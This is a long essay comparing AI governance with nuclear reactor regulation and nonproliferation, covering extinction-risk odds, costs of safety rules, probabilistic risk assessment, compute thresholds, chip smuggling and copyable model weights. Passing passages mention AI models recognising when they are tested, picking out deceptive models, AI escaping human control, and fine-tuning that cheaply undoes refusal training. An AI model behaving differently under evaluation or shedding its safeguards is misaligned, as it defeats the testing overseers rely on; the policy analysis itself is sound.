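Kelly's gambler and Jones's society use the same logarithm, but the gambler refuses all risk of ruin while the society accepts a 1 in 3 chance of it. This is because Jones counts death as zero, which is much worse than being alive but not infinitely worse. Two people who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore still disagree about whether to build it if they differ on how bad death is.

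Jones's result also depends heavily on the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls from 10 to 5, below the value of life today, and people should stop immediately, whichever of these attitudes they have. He chose both percentages as illustrations, and nobody can currently tell which is closer to the real risk.

### Whose odds?

People who study AI disagree widely about the chance of extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of it. One of Alexander's readers used one in a million as an example, and a control that halved that risk would be worth $5 per person.

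A few weeks after the essay that started the argument, Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the current AI race had around a 2% chance of playing a central role in human extinction. He thought AI had a similar chance, or maybe a higher one, of playing a central role in saving humanity. On those numbers, banning AI would not improve humanity's odds of survival, but a control that halved the 2% risk without reducing AI's chance of saving humanity would be worth $100,000 per person. Aaronson favored going ahead "with extreme caution," and his first commenter asked how that differed from regular caution.

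Someone can therefore hold both views without being a pessimist about AI. Under the costs assumed above, they have to believe that a control would lower the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point or more. A critic may be right to call that estimate absurd, but the disagreement would be about the forecast rather than whether the two views are consistent.

### Refusing is also a bet

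Another of Alexander's readers turned his argument around. This reader argued that people can pursue a technology a little at a time and stop if it goes badly, whereas refusing it altogether bets everything on the pessimists being right. The argument has some merit, because people learn from small trials, and Kelly's gambler bets again after seeing each result. But trials are only safe while people can survive the failures and notice them in time, and it is unclear whether this will remain true of AI as it becomes more capable.

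The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did a lot to make people worry about AI, has made the most ambitious case that waiting is dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

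His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds forever and live about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 33%. This calculation shows when an average gets longer, which is a long way from showing that a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable. It also leaves out people who don't exist yet, as Bostrom says.

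Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the rush towards superintelligence "abhorrent" under present circumstances. But Bostrom's models often favor a delay, usually of less than ten years, when the risk starts high and safety research is making progress. His preferred plan in many cases is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

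As a crude comparison, suppose superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, so that 62 million people would die in each year of delay. With a little over 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves about 82 million lives on average. Even on that extreme assumption, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. A ten-year delay for the same reduction would lose about ten times as many lives as it saved.

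Humanity can also, in principle, reverse a delay but not extinction. But deaths during the delay are irreversible too, and delays tend to outlast the reasons for them. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once governments have committed to them. Nuclear power went through a pause that nobody planned, and the American industry lost workers and forges before it ended. Anyone who wants to pause AI and blames regulators for what happened to reactors should want the pause to have an expiry date, or at least a clear test for ending it.

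### Everyone thinks their technology is different

Anti-nuclear activists also thought their case was special. They feared that power plants would spread nuclear weapons, which really could kill hundreds of millions of people. Their certainty probably felt much like that of people who fear AI today.

A test for what counts as special helps less than one might hope. Taleb and colleagues ask whether harm can spread through a connected system. By that test, they cleared small amounts of nuclear power and called for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which farmers have grown since the 1990s without a global catastrophe. They would answer that a good record proves nothing about ruin, since the evidence arrives too late. That is logically correct, but it also means that no amount of safe experience could change their minds, which is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who uses the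 argument without describing how the disaster would happen.

Still, some technologies are special. Engineers can say what would happen if every safety system at a reactor failed at once. The plant would release some of the radioactive material in its fuel, and the wind would carry it. The harm could be dreadful, but it has a limit, and nobody has established such a limit for AI. Aaronson thinks AI may well remain a set of tools and services that can no more plot against people than a search engine can, in which case AI safety would be much like aviation or nuclear safety. If AI does stay that way, the two cases are alike and the charge of inconsistency has a point. If AI systems come to pursue their own goals and outthink the people trying to stop them, the cases are different.

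### What the optimist has to believe

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, accept much of the complaint about nuclear power made by people who compare AI to reactors. They write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people because nuclear plants were not built. But they point out that hardly anyone thinks the nuclear age needed no new laws. Nobody seriously argues that private citizens should be free to buy as many nuclear weapons as they like.

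They then reason that an AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would probably have military uses, perhaps as important as those of fission. Leaving it entirely to the market would be no more realistic than leaving nuclear weapons to the market. So people who want no AI regulation usually rely, often without admitting it, on doubts about how capable AI will become.

This is a good argument against anyone who promises that AI will cure every disease and then describes its dangers as those of ordinary software. A system that understands viruses well enough to stop all of them will probably know a lot about making one. An optimist can reply that powerful AI will help defenders more than attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wants people to develop the defensive technologies first for this reason. But whether defenders benefit more depends on which technologies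 come first and who has them, which we can't learn from the history of reactors.

The argument doesn't justify strict AI rules either. Winter and Bullock conclude only that a transformative technology needs more than zero regulation. They want governments to avoid heavy rules now and build up their ability to act, with reporting requirements, outside audits, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies and many more expert staff. They support almost any amount of public spending on this, but oppose licensing that would allow only systems that companies had already proved safe. Because they criticize reactor rules harshly but propose quite mild rules for AI, it would be hard to accuse them of inconsistency in either direction.

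### Supporting reactors and the nonproliferation treaty

Many people want more nuclear power and fewer countries with nuclear weapons, and critics rarely call them hypocrites. Canada sells uranium and reactors, has no nuclear weapons and supports the NPT, a treaty that combines the two aims.

The same rule supports banning private bombs and allowing reactors. A ban on private bombs gives up almost nothing and guards against a colossal loss, while a ban on reactors gives up a lot of clean electricity to guard against a much smaller loss. Strictness can therefore sensibly vary between two uses of the same physics. Whether AI belongs with the bomb is a separate question, and people who support the NPT can reasonably say that it doesn't.

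### When the position really is inconsistent

Someone who wants looser reactor rules and stricter AI rules can still contradict themselves, most easily by applying the argument about extinction to unrelated harms. An AI that gives rude answers, writes bad legal advice or rejects good job applicants does limited damage that people can find and correct. If an advocate thinks the NRC requires too much proof of safety for accidents that can do only limited damage, they can't consistently demand that developers prove a customer-service chatbot safe before selling it, unless they can explain how it leads to something much worse. Ordinary rules against fraud and discrimination may well be right, but they have to be justified by the size of those harms.

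Counting deaths from delay for only one of the two technologies would also be inconsistent. An advocate who faults the NRC for ignoring deaths from coal pollution should count the patients who would have lived if AI medicine had arrived sooner.

People can also apply standards of evidence inconsistently. Some critics of the radiation rules reject the linear no-threshold model because nobody has observed the deaths it predicts at low doses. Nobody has observed AI causing human extinction either, so someone who rejects the model for that reason but accepts the extinction prediction is applying two different standards. The case for reactors over coal doesn't depend on rejecting the model.

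The link between reactors and bombs makes it hardest to hold both views consistently. People who ask others to take seriously a small chance of an enormous AI disaster have to do the same for nuclear war. Suppose a hundred new reactors replace coal plants around the world and save about 19,400 lives a year. If spreading the technology also raises the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people by 0.02 percentage points, it causes an average of 20,000 deaths a year, which cancels the whole benefit. Researchers disagree about whether civilian programmes make weapons more likely, so the true increase in risk could be zero. But the possibility gives an advocate of cheap reactors a strong reason to keep tight controls on enrichment and reprocessing, even while loosening the rules on concrete and paperwork.

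## Where does the comparison with reactors fail?

Aaronson and Andreessen cite nuclear reactors as a warning that safety rules can ruin a useful technology. People who want governments to license AI cite them as a model for regulation, since the NRC lets companies run dangerous machines and American plants have killed very few people. Someone can hold both views without contradiction and still be wrong about how much AI resembles a reactor. The warning depends on rules being able to make AI too expensive to compete, and the case for licensing depends on engineers being able to predict how an AI system will fail.

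### What rules and delays cost

Interest during years of slow construction could add billions to the cost of a single reactor. AI companies spend on that scale too, but a training run takes months, and while a new model awaits approval, the company can use its chips for other work and keep selling its previous model. At 10% annual interest, a six-month wait would add about $1.2 billion, or 5%, to the cost of a finished $25 billion model. The company would probably worry more about rivals overtaking it, which was hardly a concern for an electric utility with a local monopoly.

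Demand also differs. Utilities canceled many reactor orders partly because demand was slowing, whereas companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of American safety rules. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. All three broadly require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could.

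Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million to do the same. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 to $75 billion to train, so the testing would add 0.1% at most. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, the demands he expected next.

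The cost of American reactors nearly tripled before Three Mile Island. Even if safety rules caused only a quarter of that increase, they added about 50% to the cost, at least 25 times the percentage Alexander expects safety rules to add to the cost of AI.

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of this but rejected the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he argues that nobody can separate safety work from the rest of a company. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thinks slows the business down by far more than that. He adds that the department may well be worth it, because it also prevents bad things from happening.

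Alexander answered in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that his tenfold increase already covered this friction and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan replied that he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, while Alexander was treating it as a tax.

Both could be right. If a company releases a new model every 26 weeks and a review adds two weeks to each, the reviewers' salaries add little to its costs, but each release takes about 8% longer. Alexander's informants may have allowed for that, but he doesn't say who they were or how they arrived at ten.

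Still, the cost estimate could be badly wrong without changing the answer for someone who fears extinction. One percent of his training costs is $250 million to $750 million, or roughly $1 to $2 per American. At $10 million a life, a rule costing the higher figure is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 4.5 million. If the true cost is a hundred times higher, the rule has to lower the chance by about 1 in 45,000.

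Krishnan's better objection is that these rules may not lower the chance of a catastrophe at all. He asks what the required testing is meant to achieve, and one of his commenters pointed out that the leading companies already do nearly everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, the rules have little effect, good or bad, except at companies that would otherwise skip the tests. Alexander conceded, tentatively, that regulation does nothing or does some harm in most possible futures. He wants it for the minority in which it prevents a catastrophe, and he compared giving it up for a 1 or 2% speedup to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller."

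### Could an industry recover?

American reactor building didn't recover when demand did, because the welders had retired and the heavy forges were gone. For AI to follow the same path, the rules would have to change so often that companies abandoned training runs halfway, and AI would have to become too expensive to compete with human workers. Then so many engineers would have to leave that loosening the rules couldn't restart development, because nobody would still know how to train a large model.

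Regulation is unlikely to make the knowledge of how to train AI models disappear. Much of it is in published papers and code, and the finished models are files that can be copied. Engineers who left AI companies would mostly go on writing software. Even if one government drove out its own AI industry, companies in other countries would carry on.

But a country might still lose its lead permanently. Alexander attributes the American lead to Nvidia's chip designs and the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. He thinks China needs about ten years to catch up in chips. Krishnan also worries that the young researchers whom AI companies compete to hire will avoid those with the most compliance work. A commenter who knows many such researchers doubted this, saying that most of them want to build AI with some care.

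How much a lost lead matters depends on what AI becomes. Krishnan thinks that if it stays a useful tool, an America that falls behind ends up like Europe, which he considers bearable. If it becomes something close to a god, then "losing is forever." But the loss might not be permanent even then, because a rival a few months behind could overtake the leader if its AI improved itself faster.

### Rules that only grow

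The warning is strongest where it doesn't depend on construction and financing costs. A regulator who approves something that kills people will have to explain it to Congress, but one who delays something that would have saved people probably won't, because nobody can name the victims. Krishnan calls the result an "invisible graveyard," and delays to AI medicine could cause such deaths as easily as delays to reactors did.

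Nuclear regulators were able to compare reactors with coal plants by 1980. That year the NRC's safety advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is about 15 months' output from a large reactor. They suggested refusing any reactor expected to cause more than 10 cancer deaths over the same output, and aiming for fewer than two. Their proposed limit for reactors was therefore the lowest estimate for coal, and it gave a reactor no credit for the coal deaths it would prevent.

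Rules also tend to accumulate. Krishnan's examples are finance after the 2008 crisis, aviation after the attacks of September 11, and the regulation of medicines. If new AI rules added 2% to costs every year and nobody repealed any, AI would cost about 22% more after ten years and 49% more after twenty. Reactor costs rose by around 25% a year between 1967 and 1972, so AI rules would have to add costs much faster than 2% a year to repeat that history.

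The NRC sometimes declined to tighten its safety requirements. Around 1990, reactor designers were aiming for plants ten times less likely to suffer core damage than the agency asked. The commissioners applauded this but said they would not make the industry's target a requirement.

Alexander uses the ratchet to argue for acting early. He thinks governments overreact after a disaster, so even a small AI accident could do to the industry what September 11 did to aviation. Cheap rules that make an accident less likely would then protect AI companies from harsher rules later. The argument is plausible, but the history of reactors doesn't fit it well, because their costs were climbing for a decade before Three Mile Island.

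He agrees with the critics about rules for organizations that use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as he describes it, required schools, hospitals and employers to assess every year whether the AI they used to make decisions might discriminate, to notify everyone affected, and to let them appeal. A rule like this costs a trillion-dollar company almost nothing, but it might lead a clinic not to use AI. The warning from nuclear power applies better to these rules than to safety tests for a handful of developers.

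### Putting odds on a meltdown

For the first two decades of commercial nuclear power, regulators had no method for calculating how likely a reactor was to melt down. They worked from a list of serious accidents instead. A company had to show, for example, that the emergency cooling would still protect the core if a large cooling pipe broke and the worst single safety failure happened at the same time. Regulators still require this kind of pass-or-fail test, which engineers call deterministic analysis.

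The Reactor Safety Study, published in October 1975, introduced *probabilistic risk assessment* on a large scale. Analysts start with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system, they also draw a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the stuck valves, dead pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. They estimate the probability of each cause from test records, operating history and expert judgment. They then multiply the probabilities along every branch and add the results for the branches that end in damage.

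Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and a pipe break leads to core damage about once in 10 million years. But if a flood or a maintenance mistake also knocks out both pumps together one time in 1,000, core damage becomes about eleven times as likely. Much of the skill in estimating these risks is in finding such shared causes.

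A full assessment covers thousands of branches and estimates how often the core is damaged, how often radioactive material escapes, and how that material affects people outside the plant. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Three Mile Island accident improved the method's reputation. Equipment faults and human errors had combined there in a way that the older analysis struggled to predict.

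In 1986 the NRC set two numerical safety goals for people who live near a nuclear plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their ordinary risk of dying suddenly in an accident, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their ordinary risk of dying of cancer. These goals are hard to check directly, so NRC staff use two simpler benchmarks. A reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release, meaning a serious escape of radiation before people nearby can evacuate, less than once in 100,000 years. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces these benchmarks through decades of argument.

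If each of the 94 American power reactors exactly met the first benchmark, core damage would occur somewhere in the country about once every 106 years on average, with a 31% chance of at least one case in the next 40 years. At the second benchmark, a large early release would occur about once every 1,060 years, with a 4% chance in 40 years. Three Mile Island was an accident of the first kind but not the second, because its core partly melted without a major release.

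Reactors worldwide have had one very large release per 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the rate in the release benchmark. However, the NRC regulated neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima, and the record and the benchmark don't define releases in exactly the same way.

NRC staff use the benchmarks mainly to judge whether rules and proposed changes at plants make sense. The commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for the benchmarks to serve as licensing limits. AI proposals sometimes miss this. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) states that reactor designs "must show" an expected rate of core damage below one in 10,000 years. A regulator who refused to license an AI model because its calculated risk was too high would be stricter about such numbers than the NRC.

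### Why AI has no such numbers

A reactor pump has a known job and a record of failures, but developers don't design the parts of an AI model for particular jobs. Touzet and colleagues say developers grow a model from data and compute, so they have no blueprint for predicting what it will do. Khlaaf wants AI regulators to copy the way engineers check each part of a plant, but this is easier for the software and hardware around a model than for the model itself.

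The usual method also assumes that engineers can list the likely failures in advance, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out. A language model used for many purposes can fail in ways that nobody thought to list, and its wrong answers can look like right ones. Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that AI systems adapt to new situations, so past tests are less useful for predicting how they will behave.

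Reactor safety goals also left out the kinds of danger that worry people most about AI. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Terrorists using a model to make a virus, or an AI working against its developers, would be much more like saboteurs than like a broken pipe. Even a mature version of reactor risk assessment would help little with either.

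Wisakanto and colleagues still think the method is worth adapting. They estimate the chance of a harmful event by multiplying the chances that a model has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse does harm. Suppose an analyst puts these at 20%, 10% and 1%, which gives 1 in 5,000. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 135,000. They sensibly suggest broad bands instead of exact probabilities, but bands that wide can't show whether a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

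Better guesses about risk would help. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly hard tasks that a model could solve, then asked how likely attackers using that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This method turns a test score into an estimate of risk, but the experts have little historical data to check their estimates against.

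Not knowing the odds of an AI disaster doesn't by itself rule out licensing. The United States licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the chance of a meltdown. But those regulators could use physics to put an upper limit on what an accident would release, and then require strong containment and remote sites. Touzet and colleagues want researchers to develop AI that developers can mathematically prove is safe, partly to give regulators an equally firm basis for their decisions.

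### Making developers prove safety

Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety," in which a regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each disaster it wants to prevent, and a developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below those limits. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control or leading to a biological attack, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

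The developer could test the model's behavior, including by having people try to make it misbehave. It could also examine the model's internal workings. For example, it might show that its tools can pick out deceptive models from a group that all give the same answers. Or it could build models using methods that provide mathematical guarantees. The regulator would also look at the company's protection of the weights, emergency plans and safety culture. The IAEA already assesses safety culture at nuclear plants through interviews and site visits.

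These are sensible requests, but none of them produces a number like 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that a model fails less often than that in testing, a developer needs about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. Unlike a reactor company, an AI company could run that many quite cheaply. But the tests have to resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Attackers also search for the one request that works. According to the proposal, no finding known in 2024 about a model's internals would add much to a safety argument.

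The limits are also oddly loose. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to about 82,000 expected deaths, far more than for any reactor accident with the same probability. Wasil and colleagues don't specify whether the limit applies per year, per company or per model. If it applies per model, and ten companies each released four models a year at the limit, the total risk would be 1 in 2,500 a year, or about 1% over 25 years.

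The figures are only illustrations, and somebody has to choose the real ones. The Cold War settled what risk people accept from nuclear systems, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), but governments haven't agreed on anything similar for AI.

Licensing a specific design slowed Vogtle's builders, and it would suit AI even less. AI developers change their models all the time, and every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a regulator would have to decide how large an update must be to require a new safety case. If every update required one, Krishnan would be right about friction.

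### Who makes the decision

The head of an American utility cannot start a new reactor on their own authority. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that AI company chiefs have much more freedom. She likens them to the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because a few individuals decide to release models that could eventually harm millions. This is a reason to want a regulator like the NRC for AI, even if it can't calculate odds the way the NRC does.

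Gibbons lists the difference between nuclear safety and AI safety as one of three badly neglected parts of the nuclear analogy. Risk assessment researchers have begun studying the technical side of this difference, but politicians who talk about a new Manhattan Project rarely mention their work. She also notes that the harm from AI mostly happens after release, when people use a model for malicious purposes. A reactor's operator controls the machine that could cause the accident, whereas an AI developer may have little control over what its customers do, and almost none once it has published the weights.

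Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies are hostages of one another because one reckless firm can damage them all. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the companies could regulate themselves in the meantime, as nuclear operators managed to do.

American utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within months of Three Mile Island. But they had the NRC's backing, and most sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility lost nothing by telling another how to run its plant more safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and some of their safety knowledge also improves their products, so sharing it could help a competitor.

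## Where does the comparison with nuclear weapons fail?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually claim both that AI could do as much damage and that governments could control it in much the same way. The claim about damage is enough to answer the charge of inconsistency. But an AI treaty modeled on the NPT would also depend on the claim about control, which critics have disputed on several grounds.

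### Too many uses

Horowitz and Kahn first point to how general AI is. Fission has two big uses, electricity and bombs, and nuclear plants supply less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI writes software, reads X-rays and answers customers' emails. They accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, though in June 2025 they weren't sure this danger was real. They add that a country also gets closer to such weapons by training more physicists, and that nobody regulates doctorates like weapons, though Britain does make many foreign postgraduates get government clearance before they study subjects such as nuclear engineering.

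*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military work. An AI system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and nothing in the system separates the two uses. The paper overstates how clear the nuclear line is. It describes reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade as having no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel, and some research reactors still run on highly enriched uranium. Still, inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 60%, while no measurement of an AI model shows whether its owner wants to make medicine or poison.

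People who favor the weapons comparison reply that they don't want to control all AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would apply compute controls only to specialized AI chips, and only to prevent harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. They would not restrict a hospital's AI for reading X-rays. This answers much of the objection, but the most capable models are also the most useful, so holding them back means losing some of their benefits, while a country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no electricity or medicine.

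### Are chips like uranium?

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Economists call such inputs *excludable* because their owners can keep other people from using them. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and they think AI has no such input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that AI does have one, advanced chips. It proposes that governments treat them like enriched uranium because they are physical objects that officials can find and count, unlike data and algorithms.

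A rough calculation helps here. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that American lawmakers have used to pick out the largest models. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice it manages 35% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The company wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so it needs

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 33,000 chips

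These chips would fill about 4,100 servers. With cooling, they would draw something like 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes.

The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which at weapons grade is a ball of metal about 14 centimeters across. But as Sastry and colleagues point out, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Holdren's figures imply that about 400 modern centrifuges could enrich that much uranium from natural uranium in 100 days, using only around 100 kilowatts. By this measure, a training run would be much harder to hide than an enrichment plant, because it needs about 80 times as many machines and 400 times as much power.

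Companies already do larger training runs than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, five times as many as in the example. Developers rarely publish this figure for newer models. At $2 per chip per hour, the example run costs about $160 million, and the $25 billion that Alexander expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6 would pay for more than 100 such runs. Budgets like that also cover many experiments, so only part of the money would go to the final run.

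Many countries mine uranium, and enriching it is harder than getting it. Horowitz and Kahn's claim that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found in a few places is therefore nearly the opposite of the truth. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

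Manufacturers can also build controls into a chip, which nobody can do with uranium. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a chip that connects only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit how many could work together on one model. But chips give off no radiation. Inspectors can find tiny traces of nuclear material in a building, as Afina and Lewis note, but a customs officer can't detect a box of processors that way.

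Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger argument when they say that the chokepoint is temporary. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, so the controls delay the spread of the technology but can't stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware, from those that companies could use now to those that are still speculative. It supports Horowitz and Kahn on timing, because some of the most important mechanisms need years of research and the period in which a few companies dominate chipmaking is running out.

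Better designs have let bombs use a few times less fissile material than in 1945, and physics limits further cuts. AI developers are cutting the compute needed for a given result much faster, by roughly a factor of three a year on one of Epoch AI's estimates. At that rate, a company could repeat the 33,000-chip run with about 140 chips after five years. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this. They think compute controls may determine when a dangerous ability spreads, and perhaps to whom, but that society has to use the delay to prepare.

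### Smuggled chips

Chips are already getting past American export controls. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. According to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), the group allegedly used fake equipment to fool an American inspector. IAEA inspectors check for dummy fuel to catch the same trick. If an eight-chip server costs around $400,000, $2.5 billion buys about 50,000 chips, enough to finish the example training run in 66 days.

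China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, and called a senior manager at Nvidia the central figure. The servers held only about 1,000 chips. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the arrest of a technology company owner over a larger shipment. The allegations in both cases are unproven, but Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, writes that US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers.

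Other chips take a less direct route. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Horowitz and Kahn treat smuggling as evidence that governments can't control chips tightly enough. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chips have nothing like IAEA safeguards. Officials check buyers and make some visits after the sale, but no international agency keeps a running count of the chips. Nuclear export controls failed badly too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years before governments broke it up. The chip smuggling cases are a good reason to expect export checks to fail on their own, but they are little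 evidence of how well regular inspections would work.

### A file can be in two places

Inspectors could know where every chip in the world was and still have no control over what happens once a model exists. If the finished model in the example has a trillion weights of one byte each, the whole file is one terabyte. Someone with a one-gigabit connection, which many homes have, could send it anywhere in a little over two hours. The recipient could run it on a single server with eight suitable chips.

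The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied. A government that has one bomb and wants ten has to enrich ten times as much uranium, but someone with one copy of a model's weights can make ten thousand copies without any more training. The recipients avoid the expense of training, so the 33,000 chips are a barrier only to whoever trains the model first.

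Nuclear secrets leak as well, but Sastry and colleagues point out that a leaked weapon design has often been of limited use because the recipient still needs fissile material. Model weights are a finished product, so stealing them is more like stealing enriched uranium that can be copied. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that people who have the weights can cheaply undo this with a little extra training.

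| | Uranium for one bomb | One large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the example | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 10²⁶ operations |
| Machines running for 100 days | About 400 centrifuges | About 33,000 chips |
| Electricity | Roughly 0.1 megawatts | Roughly 45 megawatts |
| What inspectors could detect | Traces of nuclear material | Buildings, power use, purchases of equipment |
| Making a second one | The same work again | Copying a file |

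Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 they are still only some months behind. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that a company keeps private, governments may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. Governments could forbid companies to publish such models, but that would require an agreement covering the followers as well as the leaders, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their products widely.

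Horowitz and Kahn add that if open models are good enough for most business, crime and military work, countries will have less reason to collect restricted chips. That depends on the kind of danger, because compute controls are better suited to threats that need a lot of AI running at once. One person with a stolen model and eight chips might get help making a virus, and controls on data centers would do nothing to prevent it. But a government that wanted millions of AI workers running constantly would still need an enormous number of chips.

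### How much AI is too much?

A single crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, even if other countries have far better ones. Horowitz and Kahn call this binary value, because a country either has the bomb or doesn't. AI, like electricity or machine guns, gains value gradually as it improves.

It is hard to say what an AI treaty should forbid, because AI has no equivalent of a bomb's worth of uranium. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be nearly as capable as one trained with 10²⁶, and a few years later the same number of operations might produce something much more dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year, whereas the physics that determines how much uranium a bomb needs does not change.

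Because AI's value grows gradually with computing power, a country that secretly used a few extra chips would gain only a slightly better model, so inspectors could tolerate small errors. But rivals also have more reason to keep going, because a better model is useful however good the last one was. Klyman and Piliero include "advantages that don't plateau" among the features that only AI has. By contrast, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, another thousand warheads added little, which made it easier to accept limits.

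Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be binary, if it gave whoever built it first a lasting advantage. OpenAI's founders proposed their international agency specifically for superintelligence, so the objection that AI isn't binary does little to weaken their version of the comparison. But such an advantage would make their agency's job much harder. If a small lead could be decisive, a small amount of cheating would matter enormously, and the IAEA has never had to be that accurate.

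### Private companies and no Hiroshima

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that companies produced in 2023, compared with two from governments. This difference is probably the weakest of the main objections to the comparison. Private companies also run many nuclear plants, which the IAEA inspects under agreements with their governments. The largest AI training runs are also so expensive that few companies can afford them, and governments know which companies these are.

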